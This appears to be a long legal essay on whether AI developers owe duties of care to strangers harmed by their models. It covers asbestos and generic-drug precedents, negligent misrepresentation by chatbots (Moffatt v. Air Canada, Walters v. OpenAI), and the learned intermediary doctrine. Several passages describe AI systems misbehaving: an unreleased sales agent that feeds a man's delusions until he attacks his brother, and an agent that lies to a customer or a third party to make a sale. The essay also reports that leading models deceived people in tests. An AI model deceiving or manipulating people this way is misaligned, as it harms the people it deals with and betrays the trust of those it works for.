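The California Supreme Court tightened this in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). Special Electric had brokered sales of a particularly dangerous type of asbestos to Johns-Manville, which put it into pipes. William Webb handled the pipes at work and developed a fatal cancer. The court held that a supplier must either warn its customer or sell to one that knows or should know of the specific danger, and must also actually and reasonably rely on the customer to warn the people who use the product. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but Special Electric still lost because it had not established that it relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

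Applied to AI, this doctrine favors a developer that documents its model's known failures and sells to a hospital software company with its own testing staff. It does little for a developer that withholds its test results, since a customer can't know about a flaw that only the developer has seen. A developer that releases an open-weight model doesn't know who its customers are, so it can hardly claim to have judged them reliable. The doctrine is also a defense only to the claim that the developer failed to warn. If the neighbor claims that the model was badly designed or carelessly tested, the customer's sophistication is at most part of the argument about causation.

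### Why the terms of service don't bind her

Developers usually make customers agree to terms that limit liability, forbid certain uses and send disputes to arbitration. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so the developer cannot use these terms to take away the claim of a neighbor who never agreed to them. The lack of a contract, which defeated Winterbottom's claim in 1842, therefore protects the neighbor. Likewise, the "as is" clause in an open-weight license affects the downloader at most. Relatives who sue over a user's death are a harder case, because some states treat their claim as derived from the user's own.

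The terms can still require the firm to reimburse the developer for whatever it has to pay the neighbor, which helps if the firm has money. They can also be used as evidence. A clause that forbids advice about hazardous chemicals may help to show that the developer took care, but it also shows that the developer foresaw the danger.

### Copies the developer never sold

A California appeals court has extended a drug maker's duty of care to a patient who took only another company's version of its drug. Elizabeth Conte took generic Reglan, a stomach drug, for almost four years and developed a disorder that causes involuntary movements. She sued Wyeth, which sold the brand-name version. In *Conte v. Wyeth* (2008), the court held that Wyeth owed her a duty of care over the information it published about the drug, because doctors foreseeably rely on that information when they prescribe either version.

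The California Supreme Court adopted the same position in *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017). Twins alleged that a generic asthma drug their mother took to prevent premature labor had damaged their developing brains. Novartis had sold its rights to the brand in 2001, six years before the mother took the generic. All seven justices agreed that a brand-name maker owes generic users a duty to warn, and four of them held that Novartis could still be liable for failing to add a warning while it owned the brand.

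Federal drug law explains much of this. A generic maker must copy the brand's label, including any defects, and only the brand-name maker can strengthen the warning on its own initiative. The US Supreme Court had also held in 2011 that federal law blocks most failure-to-warn claims against generic makers, so a patient who could not sue the brand-name company would often have nobody to sue.

Most courts have still refused such claims, including the supreme courts of Iowa and West Virginia. They usually reason that a manufacturer is liable only for its own products. The brand-name company earned nothing from the generic, which a competitor sold. These courts also worry that the cost would fall on companies that develop new drugs. Massachusetts took a middle position in 2018 and allowed such claims only where the brand-name maker was reckless.

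A developer that publishes a model's weights resembles Wyeth in some ways. It expects others to copy its work, and flaws in the original can carry over into the copies. But no law forces a firm that builds on the model to keep the flaws. The firm can retrain the model, add filters or choose another one, and the injured person can sue the firm for failing to do so. The developer also has less control than a brand-name drug company, which can change the label on every generic by changing its own. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it.

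The neighbor's claim is stronger than Conte's in one respect, because Conte's pills contained nothing that Wyeth had made, whereas the cleaning app runs on the developer's own model. The neighbor can therefore argue that hers is an ordinary component case. The drug cases are closer to one in which a rival trains its own model to imitate the developer's. Conway relied on a generic-drug case in *Garcia* when she held that making technology public is not the same as supplying a part, so a plaintiff hurt by the imitation would probably lose against the developer in most states.

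### Ramakrishnan's case for ordinary negligence

All of this assumes that someone has sold or distributed a product. Ramakrishnan argues that product liability, which applies only to commercial sale or distribution, does not cover several ways developers can hurt strangers. An insider might steal a carelessly guarded model and use it to kill people. A foreign adversary might intercept a copy on its way to a government laboratory, or a spy might take one from an outside tester that the developer had not vetted. The developer might also cause harm with a model it uses only internally. In his example, an unreleased sales agent chats with people on message boards and encourages a man's delusions about his brother until the man attacks him.

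Like the neighbor, the brother is a stranger to the developer. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence covers the brother and all the other victims because the general duty of care depends on creating a risk, not on making a sale. For theft, he cites a 2008 Florida Supreme Court decision, which held that a laboratory with anthrax had a duty to guard it against thieves.

It is less clear whether product liability covers free open-weight releases. Companies that give products away to promote their business count as commercial distributors, so product liability might cover a developer that publishes a model to increase demand for something else it sells. Ramakrishnan thinks it almost certainly does not cover a release without a commercial motive. Courts could stretch the rules to include one, but because product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, it would then probably also cover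 a hobbyist who had put the model into an app and shared it online.

Suppose the developer of the cleaning app's model had published the model for free. Under Ramakrishnan's approach, the neighbor could skip the product liability argument and ask a jury whether the developer took reasonable care before a release it could not undo. Testing a model on common household chemicals costs little, so a developer that did no such testing would have trouble defending itself.

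Causation would be harder. The neighbor would have to show that this model was running inside the app, that the flaw was there before the firm altered it, and that more testing would have prevented the harm. Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, thinks the last requirement will defeat many claims because nobody can trace an answer through the inner workings of a model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof required when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz* (1998), a federal appeals court let a factfinder infer causation where the careless act had made a particular kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident had happened. This would help the neighbor show that more testing would have prevented the harm, but not that the flaw was there before the firm altered the model.

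The developer would next argue that the firm's own carelessness broke the chain of causation. Under section 449 of the Second Restatement, a third party's act does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. Small firms will predictably build apps on free models without much testing, so their lack of testing should not by itself excuse the developer. The developer would have a better defense if the firm had deliberately removed a working safeguard or ignored a published correction for two years.

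Open-weight models also benefit the public because outsiders can inspect them, adapt them and run them without sending private data to anyone. The developer captures little of this benefit, so making it pay for every injury would discourage releases that do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan sees this as a reason to prefer negligence, since a jury can count public benefits when deciding what care was reasonable. He also notes that open release makes it harder for victims to prove which model was involved, whereas a developer that sells access can keep logs. Strict liability would therefore favor open release, even though it is riskier. Negligence has the same flaw, but under it the developer also has to weigh the chance that a jury will find the release itself careless.

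I think Ramakrishnan is right that negligence covers more of these cases than product liability, though it may protect openness less than he hopes. Jurors will have an injured person in front of them, while the people who benefit from a free model are scattered and mostly unaware of the trial. Fear of lawsuits can also do harm even when defendants win. After the implant litigation, DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to shield them. Ramakrishnan accepts that a court with similar worries about open models could make an exception to the general duty.

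### How far away can the claimant be?

The neighbor is at least physically close to the accident. School districts that sued social media companies were further removed, since they had never used the platforms and had suffered no bodily harm. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered their claims under the laws of nineteen states in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction/Personal Injury Products Liability Litigation* (2024). The districts alleged that Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube had designed their platforms to be addictive, and that schools had paid to hire counselors, retrain teachers, buy magnetic pouches to lock away phones and repair vandalized buildings as a result.

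The companies argued that these losses derived from the students' injuries and were too remote. Gonzalez Rogers mostly disagreed. Hospital districts had lost a similar case against tobacco companies, but they were suing for the cost of treating smokers, who could sue for themselves. Students, by contrast, could not sue for the cost of a school's extra counselors.

She also thought the companies could have foreseen the schools' losses. The complaint quoted the line "Winning Teens = Winning High Schools" from an internal Meta document, and TikTok had acknowledged sending notifications during the school day. She drew some support from an appeals court decision in favor of Mexico, which had sued American gun makers over cartel violence. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025 because Mexico had not adequately alleged that the gun makers aided and abetted illegal sales, not because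 its losses were too remote.

Gonzalez Rogers excluded claims based on the same protected features that she had cut from the individual users' case, and claims over harm from outsiders' unforeseeable conduct. In one TikTok trend, for example, students filmed themselves vandalizing school bathrooms. A platform's general knowledge that people might post such things was not enough for the districts to continue. They could continue if a company had itself made a filter that generated a specific dangerous challenge, or perhaps if it had paid cash prizes to participants.

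Breathitt County, a Kentucky school district, brought the test case. After a hearing in January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to end it before trial (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*). The companies then settled for $27 million (Bloomberg Government, *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*), so no jury considered the schools' theory. About 1,200 other districts have filed similar suits (JURIST, *Meta settles first lawsuit over harm to children's mental health*, 2026).

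A school that blamed an AI developer for a model inside another firm's homework app would have a harder time, because the social media companies dealt with students directly and allegedly targeted schools. A developer that knows only that some of its customers will be careless looks more like a platform that knows only in general that some users behave badly. The school would need evidence that the developer had contributed to the particular harm or expected it.

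### The English answer

No English court has yet decided a case like the neighbor's. The most careful prediction comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group led by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody intended. The taskforce published it on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya expects it to be persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

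Lavy and colleagues expect contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, and negligence to govern claims by outsiders. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that they distinguish sharply between narrow and general tools. The developer of a tool that reads medical scans may owe patients a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, stresses that, in their view, such a developer may still owe a duty when a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm.

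The neighbor's case would therefore depend on whether cleaning advice was a foreseeable use. A&O Shearman notes that this may be hard to show for a model with so many possible uses. But individual uses can still be foreseeable. A developer that advertises its model as a household assistant, for example, should expect questions about drains.

The model's independence would be a weak excuse for the developer. Lavy and colleagues compare autonomous AI to a child, whose choices English courts don't usually treat as breaking the chain of causation. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

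A developer might also owe a duty because it created a "source of danger", for example by releasing a model without suitable safeguards when it knew the harm that misuse could cause. Lavy and colleagues call this "not impossible" but expect it to be rare, and compare the developer to a knife manufacturer who knows that some buyers are violent. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage. It cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which a worker fell to his death while working on a ship that had been sold for scrap. The seller allegedly knew that the ship would probably end up in a Bangladeshi yard with dangerous working practices. The worker's widow had no dealings with the seller, and other companies were involved between them. The Court of Appeal allowed her claim to continue because a duty was arguable, but did not decide whether the seller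 owed one.

Strict liability would not help the English neighbor. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently covers AI only inside physical goods, such as robots, though the Law Commission plans to review this.

Some victims can avoid having to prove that the developer owed them a duty by suing the organization that used its product. A hospital is liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it chose the tool carefully, because it cannot delegate its duty to its patients. It can then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute. But the statute allows this only if the developer was also liable to the patient, so the hospital has to prove the same duty the patient would have had to prove, unless its contract provides otherwise.

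## When does relying on an AI system's answer create a duty?

The neighbor with the scarred lungs can sue a developer she has never dealt with because her injury is physical. Suppose instead that the cleaning app wrongly tells the tenant that his landlord has to pay for a new drain. He spends $900 on a plumber, and the landlord refuses to reimburse him. His loss is purely economic, so the general duty that protects the neighbor does not cover it. His best chance is a claim for negligent misrepresentation, the tort of carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. For this tort, the duty of care depends on a relationship, and judges have disagreed for a century about how close it has to be.

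### Which readers can sue

In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans hired public weighers to certify the weight of 905 bags and send the buyers a copy of the certificate. The buyers paid by the certified weight, then discovered that the bags were nearly 12,000 pounds short. They had no contract with the weighers, but the New York Court of Appeals let them recover the $1,261.26 they had overpaid. Judge Cardozo reasoned that the weighers knew who the buyers were and sent them the certificate so that they would pay, which made the buyers' reliance the "end and aim of the transaction".

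Nine years later, in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) refused to extend that duty to a lender who had relied on a careless audit. The accountants had given their client, a rubber importer, 32 signed copies of a balance sheet that put its net worth at more than $1 million, when it was actually insolvent. An employee had entered about $700,000 of invented sales in the ledger, and a junior accountant included them in the total without checking. Ultramares relied on one of the copies when it lent the importer money, and the importer went bankrupt within a year.

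A jury awarded the lender, Ultramares, $187,576.32. Cardozo agreed that jurors could find the audit careless, and the accountants knew their client would show the balance sheet to banks and other lenders. But he held that they owed those lenders no duty of care, because one mistake could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He distinguished *MacPherson* because the car maker there had released a physical force, whereas Ultramares sought the same liability for words. He did hold that the accountants owed all those lenders a duty not to defraud them.

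Under section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information to guide others "in their business transactions" is liable to readers who justifiably relied on it. The reader must belong to a limited group whom the supplier intends to guide, or knows that its customer intends to guide. The loss must also come from the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind.

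The casebook chapter *Economic Harm* gives the example of an auditor whose client wants to borrow $50,000 from a bank. If the client does not name a bank, the auditor owes a duty to whichever bank makes the loan. If the client names Bank B and then borrows from Bank A, the auditor owes no duty to Bank A.

Courts read the rule strictly. In *Nycal v. KPMG* (1998), an investor bought control of a company, allegedly relying on KPMG's audit in the company's annual report, and lost its entire investment. KPMG had learned of the deal only a few days before it closed. Massachusetts's highest court found no duty because an auditor must actually know of the group of readers and the particular transaction, although an auditor that deliberately avoids this knowledge can still owe a duty.

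According to *Economic Harm*, almost half the states followed section 552 by about 2000, and only a few extended the duty to every foreseeable reader. New York was stricter and required some conduct by the accountant that linked it to the reader. In 1992 its highest court held that a lender could not create a duty by phoning the auditor to say it was relying on the audit. If a call were enough, every lender could get free insurance by making one.

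Similar limits apply to careless acts other than statements. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the California Supreme Court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor for business it lost because the contractor was slow to renovate its premises. The contractor had dealt only with the county that owned the building, but the work was meant to benefit the restaurant. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court denied recovery to shops that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away. The losses were foreseeable, but the gas company had not carelessly carried out any transaction meant to benefit the shops.

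English judges ask whether the speaker assumed responsibility for the statement. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked, through its bank, whether a client could pay its bills. The client's bank, Heller, replied free of charge that the client was good for its ordinary business. The client went into liquidation and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who assumes responsibility for information can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. Lord Devlin called such a relationship "equivalent to contract". The agency's claim still failed because Heller had given its answer "without responsibility".

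### What these tests would ask of a chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot a question resembles the buyers in *Glanzer* more than the lender in *Ultramares*. A chatbot does seem to raise Cardozo's fear of indeterminate liability, because it answers hundreds of millions of people, its developer does not know what they will do with the answers, and one flaw in the model can produce the same mistake in thousands of conversations. But the lender was reading a document that the accountants had prepared for somebody else, while a chatbot composes each answer for the person who asked. If a shopkeeper pastes in her lease and asks whether she can leave early, the purpose of the reply is to guide her decision, just as the purpose of the certificate in *Glanzer* was to determine the buyers' payment. The people she forwards the reply to are in the lender's position.

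The developer's best response is that it did not know about the shopkeeper's lease. She told the model about it, but probably nobody at the company read her message, and the *Nycal* court required actual knowledge of the transaction. If a court attributes what a model processes to the company, she probably belongs to the limited group under section 552. If it doesn't, the developer knows only that people in general rely on chatbots, which is too vague to satisfy that section. Courts have not settled this question. The New York phone-call case helps the developer less than it might seem, because the lender in that case was not the auditor's client, while the shopkeeper is the chatbot's own user.

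Section 552 also covers only guidance in business transactions, so it may not help the tenant with the blocked drain or someone who asks about a divorce. The reliance must also be justifiable. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted by the think tank AEI, users should not rely on answers "as a sole source of truth or factual information". In England, this clause resembles the disclaimer in Heller, but a later statute lets judges reject unreasonable disclaimers. In 1989 the House of Lords refused to let a firm of surveyors use its disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house.

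People who use the developer's own chatbot usually have a contract with the developer, so they don't need tort law to establish a relationship, but the contract probably limits what they can recover. The tenant's problem is establishing a relationship at all. He used another company's app and may not know whose model it runs on. If he has never heard of the developer, it is difficult to say he relied on it.

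### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. It linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week and did not get the refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

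In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Rivers (2024) found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because of "their commercial relationship as a service provider and consumer". The airline had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and it had not done so. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

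Moffatt sued only the airline, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the decision does not show who built it or whether it ran on a general-purpose model. Rivers based the airline's duty on Moffatt being its customer, and that reasoning would not extend to the builder anyway, since Moffatt bought nothing from it. To succeed against the builder in a Canadian court, Moffatt would have to establish proximity. The sandwich-shop franchisees who lost to the meat processor arguably had a closer connection to it than Moffatt had to the chatbot's builder.

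The ruling is also weak authority against other deployers. A small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind the courts. In a post to a mailing list for private-law scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analyzed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline.

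### *Walters v. OpenAI*

An American radio host sued a developer directly, but for defamation rather than negligence. Defamation law protects people against false statements that damage their reputation, and it has never required a relationship between the speaker and the victim.

A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, who hosts two nationally syndicated shows, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025), his appears to be the first suit alleging that a chatbot produced defamatory content. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

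Cason held that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists her reasons. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the document and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate answers. Riehl had seen the chatbot make things up before, and he had the real complaint to check against. Within about 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false.

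This reasoning applies readily to negligent misrepresentation, because a reader who does not believe an answer does not rely on it. But Riehl was unusually well informed, and Cason considered the disclaimers together with everything else Riehl knew. Her ruling does not establish that a disclaimer alone would defeat a claim by someone who believed the chatbot. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman observes that if disclaimers were enough, there would be no point in bringing such suits.

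Cason also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it invented facts. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability. Plaintiffs who sue for negligence should expect the same answer, so they will need to identify a precaution the developer skipped. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. According to Goldman's blog, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that judges hold it to.

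Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. Lawyers would argue over whether a made-up accusation of embezzlement is a clear flaw or an ordinary mistake.

Walters also conceded that he suffered no actual damages, which made his case a poor test of the law. A Minnesota case is a stronger test. A solar company sued Google because its AI Overview, a summary above the search results, contained the false statement that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Quinn Emanuel reports that customers canceled contracts and that the company claims between $110 million and $210 million in damages. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to state court.

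The Minnesota readers were members of the public who saw the claim next to cited sources, and the cancellations suggest that some of them believed it. The solar company could not easily sue for negligent misrepresentation, because it was the customers who relied on the claim. It may be able to sue for defamation over the same financial loss, even without any relationship with Google.

Lidsky and Daves, in *Inevitable Errors*, propose replacing this uncertainty with fixed obligations. Developers would have to warn users how often models invent facts and keep search records for a limited time, so that victims can prove what a chatbot wrote. Developers that complied would count as distributors, like bookshops, which are generally liable only for defamation they knew or should have known about. The proposal would help people like Walters more than people who lose money by trusting an answer,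 because a clear warning would make the latter's reliance harder to justify.

### When a wrong answer injures someone

American law gives more protection to people who suffer physical harm because of false information. Under section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, anyone who negligently gives another person false information is liable for physical harm that results when that person reasonably relies on it. The duty also covers third parties whom the speaker should expect the reliance to endanger, and it does not require a limited group or a business transaction.

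The California Supreme Court applied section 311 in *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997). School districts had written glowing references for an administrator without mentioning accusations of sexual misconduct. Another district hired him, and a student there alleged that he had assaulted her. The court allowed her to sue the districts that wrote the letters, although she had never read them. By the same reasoning, the driver whom the drowsy patient hit would not need to have seen the app's advice about the patient's painkiller to sue.

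Courts have been reluctant to apply this duty to publishers. In *Winter v. Putnam* (1991), two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick mushrooms for a meal. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* recounts that they became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court rejected their negligence and strict liability claims, holding that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of the books it publishes. It feared that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas.

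The same court had treated published information differently in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981). Jeppesen made charts for pilots from government data, and an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas while the crew was using one. The chart's figures were accurate, but it drew two views of the approach at very different scales, which could mislead a pilot. The court held that the chart was a defective product. In *Winter*, the judges compared a flight chart to a compass and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

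A chatbot's answer can resemble the mushroom guide in *Winter* or a compass reading. An essay on woodland fungi is like the guide, but an answer about whether a mushroom in a user's photograph is safe to eat is closer to a compass reading, because it gives the user a single result to act on. *Winter* is also a weaker defense for a developer than for a publisher. Putnam, which had not written the guide, argued that it should not have to check other people's work, but a developer's own model writes the answer.

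Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, considered how courts might choose between such comparisons in her 2023 article "Negligent AI Speech". According to Margot Kaminski's review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, Bambauer thinks that if AI output is like a book, developers will not and should not be liable for errors that injure people, but if it is more like specialized professional advice, they may owe a higher duty. Bambauer also compares AI systems to "wandering precocious children", whose parents can be liable for failing to supervise them. Under this analogy, courts would consider whether the developer looks for recurring harms and acts on them.

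According to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' summary, *Negligent AI Speech*, Bambauer recommends that courts start with a presumption that favors developers, under which AI output creates the same duties as Google search results or mass media. But in her introduction, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* reprints, she notes that a few rich companies will produce much of the false information that millions of separate people used to produce. That seems a good reason to doubt the presumption, because a chatbot's mistake often has no other source, whereas a search engine sends people to pages that others wrote, so there is usually another author to blame. Bambauer also warns that existing duty rules could prove too broad, too narrow or both.

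### An AI agent that commits fraud

The victim may have no claim against the developer when the harm is financial and the false statement comes from an AI agent acting for somebody else. Ramakrishnan imagines a user telling a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model deciding to defraud someone to do so. Suppose the business sells cameras, and the agent tells a customer that a used camera is new, so she pays $2,000 for something worth $300. Suppose also that the developer never tested whether its model would lie to make a sale.

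A woman who loses $1,700 by relying on what a shop's AI agent told her cannot sue the developer for fraud if nobody there meant to deceive her, because the law does not treat the model as a person whose wrongs the developer must answer for. If she sues for negligence, she needs a relationship with the developer because her loss is purely economic. Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts probably does not establish one, because the shop used the agent to address her and the developer never invited her to rely on anything. Strict product liability does not generally cover purely economic losses either.

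Ramakrishnan suggests that nobody would be liable unless the law changes, but that seems too pessimistic. The shop promised a new camera and delivered a used one, so if it is still in business, the buyer could probably sue it for breach of contract, much as Moffatt recovered from the airline. The gap is more serious when the victim is not a customer. In another of his examples, a user sends an agent to buy party supplies, and it gets into an unrelated conversation and defrauds a third party who has no contract with anyone involved.

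The law has gaps for other wrongs too. Ramakrishnan describes a security system that wrongly identifies a shopper as a thief and locks her in. False imprisonment is an intentional tort, and most common-law courts do not recognize a negligent version of it, so the developer of a carelessly tested system would owe her nothing if she was not physically hurt.

He proposes a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. That duty would fill these gaps. He rejects a general duty to avoid enabling fraud because it would reach too far. For example, someone who teaches a teenager to code should not normally face a jury just because the teenager later used those skills to cheat people online.

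His first argument is that many developers have promised governments, including the US government, to guard against this kind of behavior. Courts could enforce these promises through estoppel, a doctrine that can stop people from going back on representations that others relied on. He concedes that the camera buyer did not rely on any such promise. But governments obtained the promises partly to protect people like her, and they may have put off regulation because of them. Product liability developed similarly, from sellers' implied promises to their customers into a duty to the wider public. The argument is weak against a developer that promised nothing, and companies might stop making voluntary commitments if courts enforced them this way.

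He also argues that courts have created new torts when the law fell behind widely shared views of right and wrong, as they did with invasion of privacy. Courts have been more willing to protect people from financial loss when those people depend heavily on the defendant's care, as someone dealing with a convincing AI agent does.

The most useful precedent is probably *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), from the same New York court that decided *Ultramares*. An investment bank's employee defrauded outsiders, and the court let a victim sue the bank for negligent supervision because it knew or should have known that he was likely to commit fraud. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely economic. Ramakrishnan thinks the case against an AI developer is stronger because the developer made the agent, whereas the bank only hired the employee. Researchers have also caught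 leading models deceiving people in tests, so developers can foresee the risk. But the bank had warning signs about one employee and could have watched him, whereas a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot supervise every copy.

Cardozo's fear of unlimited liability remains. Ramakrishnan would at first protect only victims whose reliance on the agent was reasonable, as the tort of deceit traditionally requires, and he is unsure whether to go further. This excludes some victims, but a flaw in a popular model could still deceive a million reasonable people. Cardozo accepted such liability for accountants who lied but not for careless ones. The proposed duty would make a careless developer liable for its agent's lies, a combination he never had to consider. A cautious court could begin by requiring recklessness, a limit that Ramakrishnan suggests for others in the supply chain,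 such as outside testers. The camera buyer would then need evidence that the developer knew its model was likely to deceive customers and released it anyway.

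## What changes when a doctor or lawyer stands between the AI system and the person harmed?

Suppose that the patient who took too much painkiller got her prescription from a doctor instead of using an app. The doctor had asked a general-purpose model how much to prescribe and used the dose it gave. He owes her a duty of care, so she can sue him for malpractice. The developer will argue that it met any duty it had by warning doctors that the model makes mistakes. Drug makers have made this kind of argument since the 1940s, usually with success.

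### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

A manufacturer ordinarily has to warn the people who use its product. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug can warn the doctor instead. *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (Guidea and Russo, 2014) traces the rule to a New York case of 1948 and its name to *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), in which a federal appeals court called the doctor "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer". The drug had damaged a patient's eyesight, and the court reasoned that a doctor who knew the early symptoms could probably have prevented the injury. Sterling had not warned doctors adequately, and the patient won.

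An appendix that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others submitted to the Arizona Supreme Court quotes an Arkansas case, *West v. Searle* (1991), for the usual reasons a drug manufacturer may warn the doctor instead of the patient. The patient relies on the doctor's independent decision that the drug suits her. The manufacturer often has no practical way to reach her, and a direct warning might interfere with her relationship with her doctor. These reasons rest on the fact that she cannot legally get the drug without a doctor.

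The modern version of the learned intermediary doctrine is section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute approved in May 1997, according to Reed Smith (1998), a law firm that defends drug makers. The maker must give reasonable warnings to the doctors and other providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. If it knows or has reason to know that they will not be in that position, it must warn the patient. Arizona adopted this wording in 2016, according to Reed Smith's *One headcount to learned intermediary rule them all*. West Virginia's highest court rejected the doctrine in 2007, when Chief Justice Davis wrote that drug makers owe consumers the same duty to warn as other manufacturers, but the state's legislature adopted the doctrine in 2016.

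Drug makers can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, but courts have made exceptions where the reasons for that rule don't hold. In *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), a nurse at a Texas clinic gave a baby polio vaccine, and the baby developed polio. No doctor had weighed the risk for that child, so a federal appeals court held that the vaccine's maker had to see that a warning reached her parents. *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999) concerned Norplant, a contraceptive implant that Wyeth had advertised directly to women. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a company that markets a drug to consumers cannot rely on their doctors to deliver all the warnings. It limited the ruling by presuming that warnings approved by federal regulators are adequate. Few other courts have adopted this exception.

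Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker still owes the patient a duty, but meets it by warning her doctor. If the warning is inadequate, she can sue the maker even though they have never dealt with each other. The doctrine covers only warnings, so it is no defense to a claim that the maker tested its product carelessly. In one respect it is more generous to makers than the rule in *Webb*, which required an asbestos seller to show that it actually relied on its customer to warn users. A drug maker that has properly warned the doctor does not have to check that he tells his patients.

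### Can the doctor catch the model's mistakes?

Section 6(d) covers prescription drugs and medical devices. Some AI systems that read scans count as devices, but a general-purpose chatbot ordinarily does not, so a court would have to extend the rule by analogy, which is plausible. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* describes related doctrines under which a skilled professional between the manufacturer and the end user can break the chain of causation.

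Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug maker can generally meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The best argument for extending the rule to AI developers is that the doctor knows his patient. He may know that she weighs 45 kilograms or already takes a sedative, while the model has only what he typed. But he also has to know where the model tends to go wrong. A drug label lists side effects he can watch for, but a general-purpose model can make a mistake on any subject, and a notice that it "can make mistakes" gives him no reason to doubt one answer more than another. A developer that had measured how often its model gets sedative doses wrong could give a much more useful warning.

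A doctor's independent judgment is harder to rely on when the software gives no source he can check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act (2016), some software that advises clinicians escapes regulation as a medical device if the clinicians can "independently review" the basis for its recommendations. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* suggests that Congress expected doctors to override bad advice. A doctor can do that if the software cites a dosing guideline he can open. If the model only writes a plausible explanation, he can judge whether it makes sense, but it may not reflect how the model arrived at the dose.

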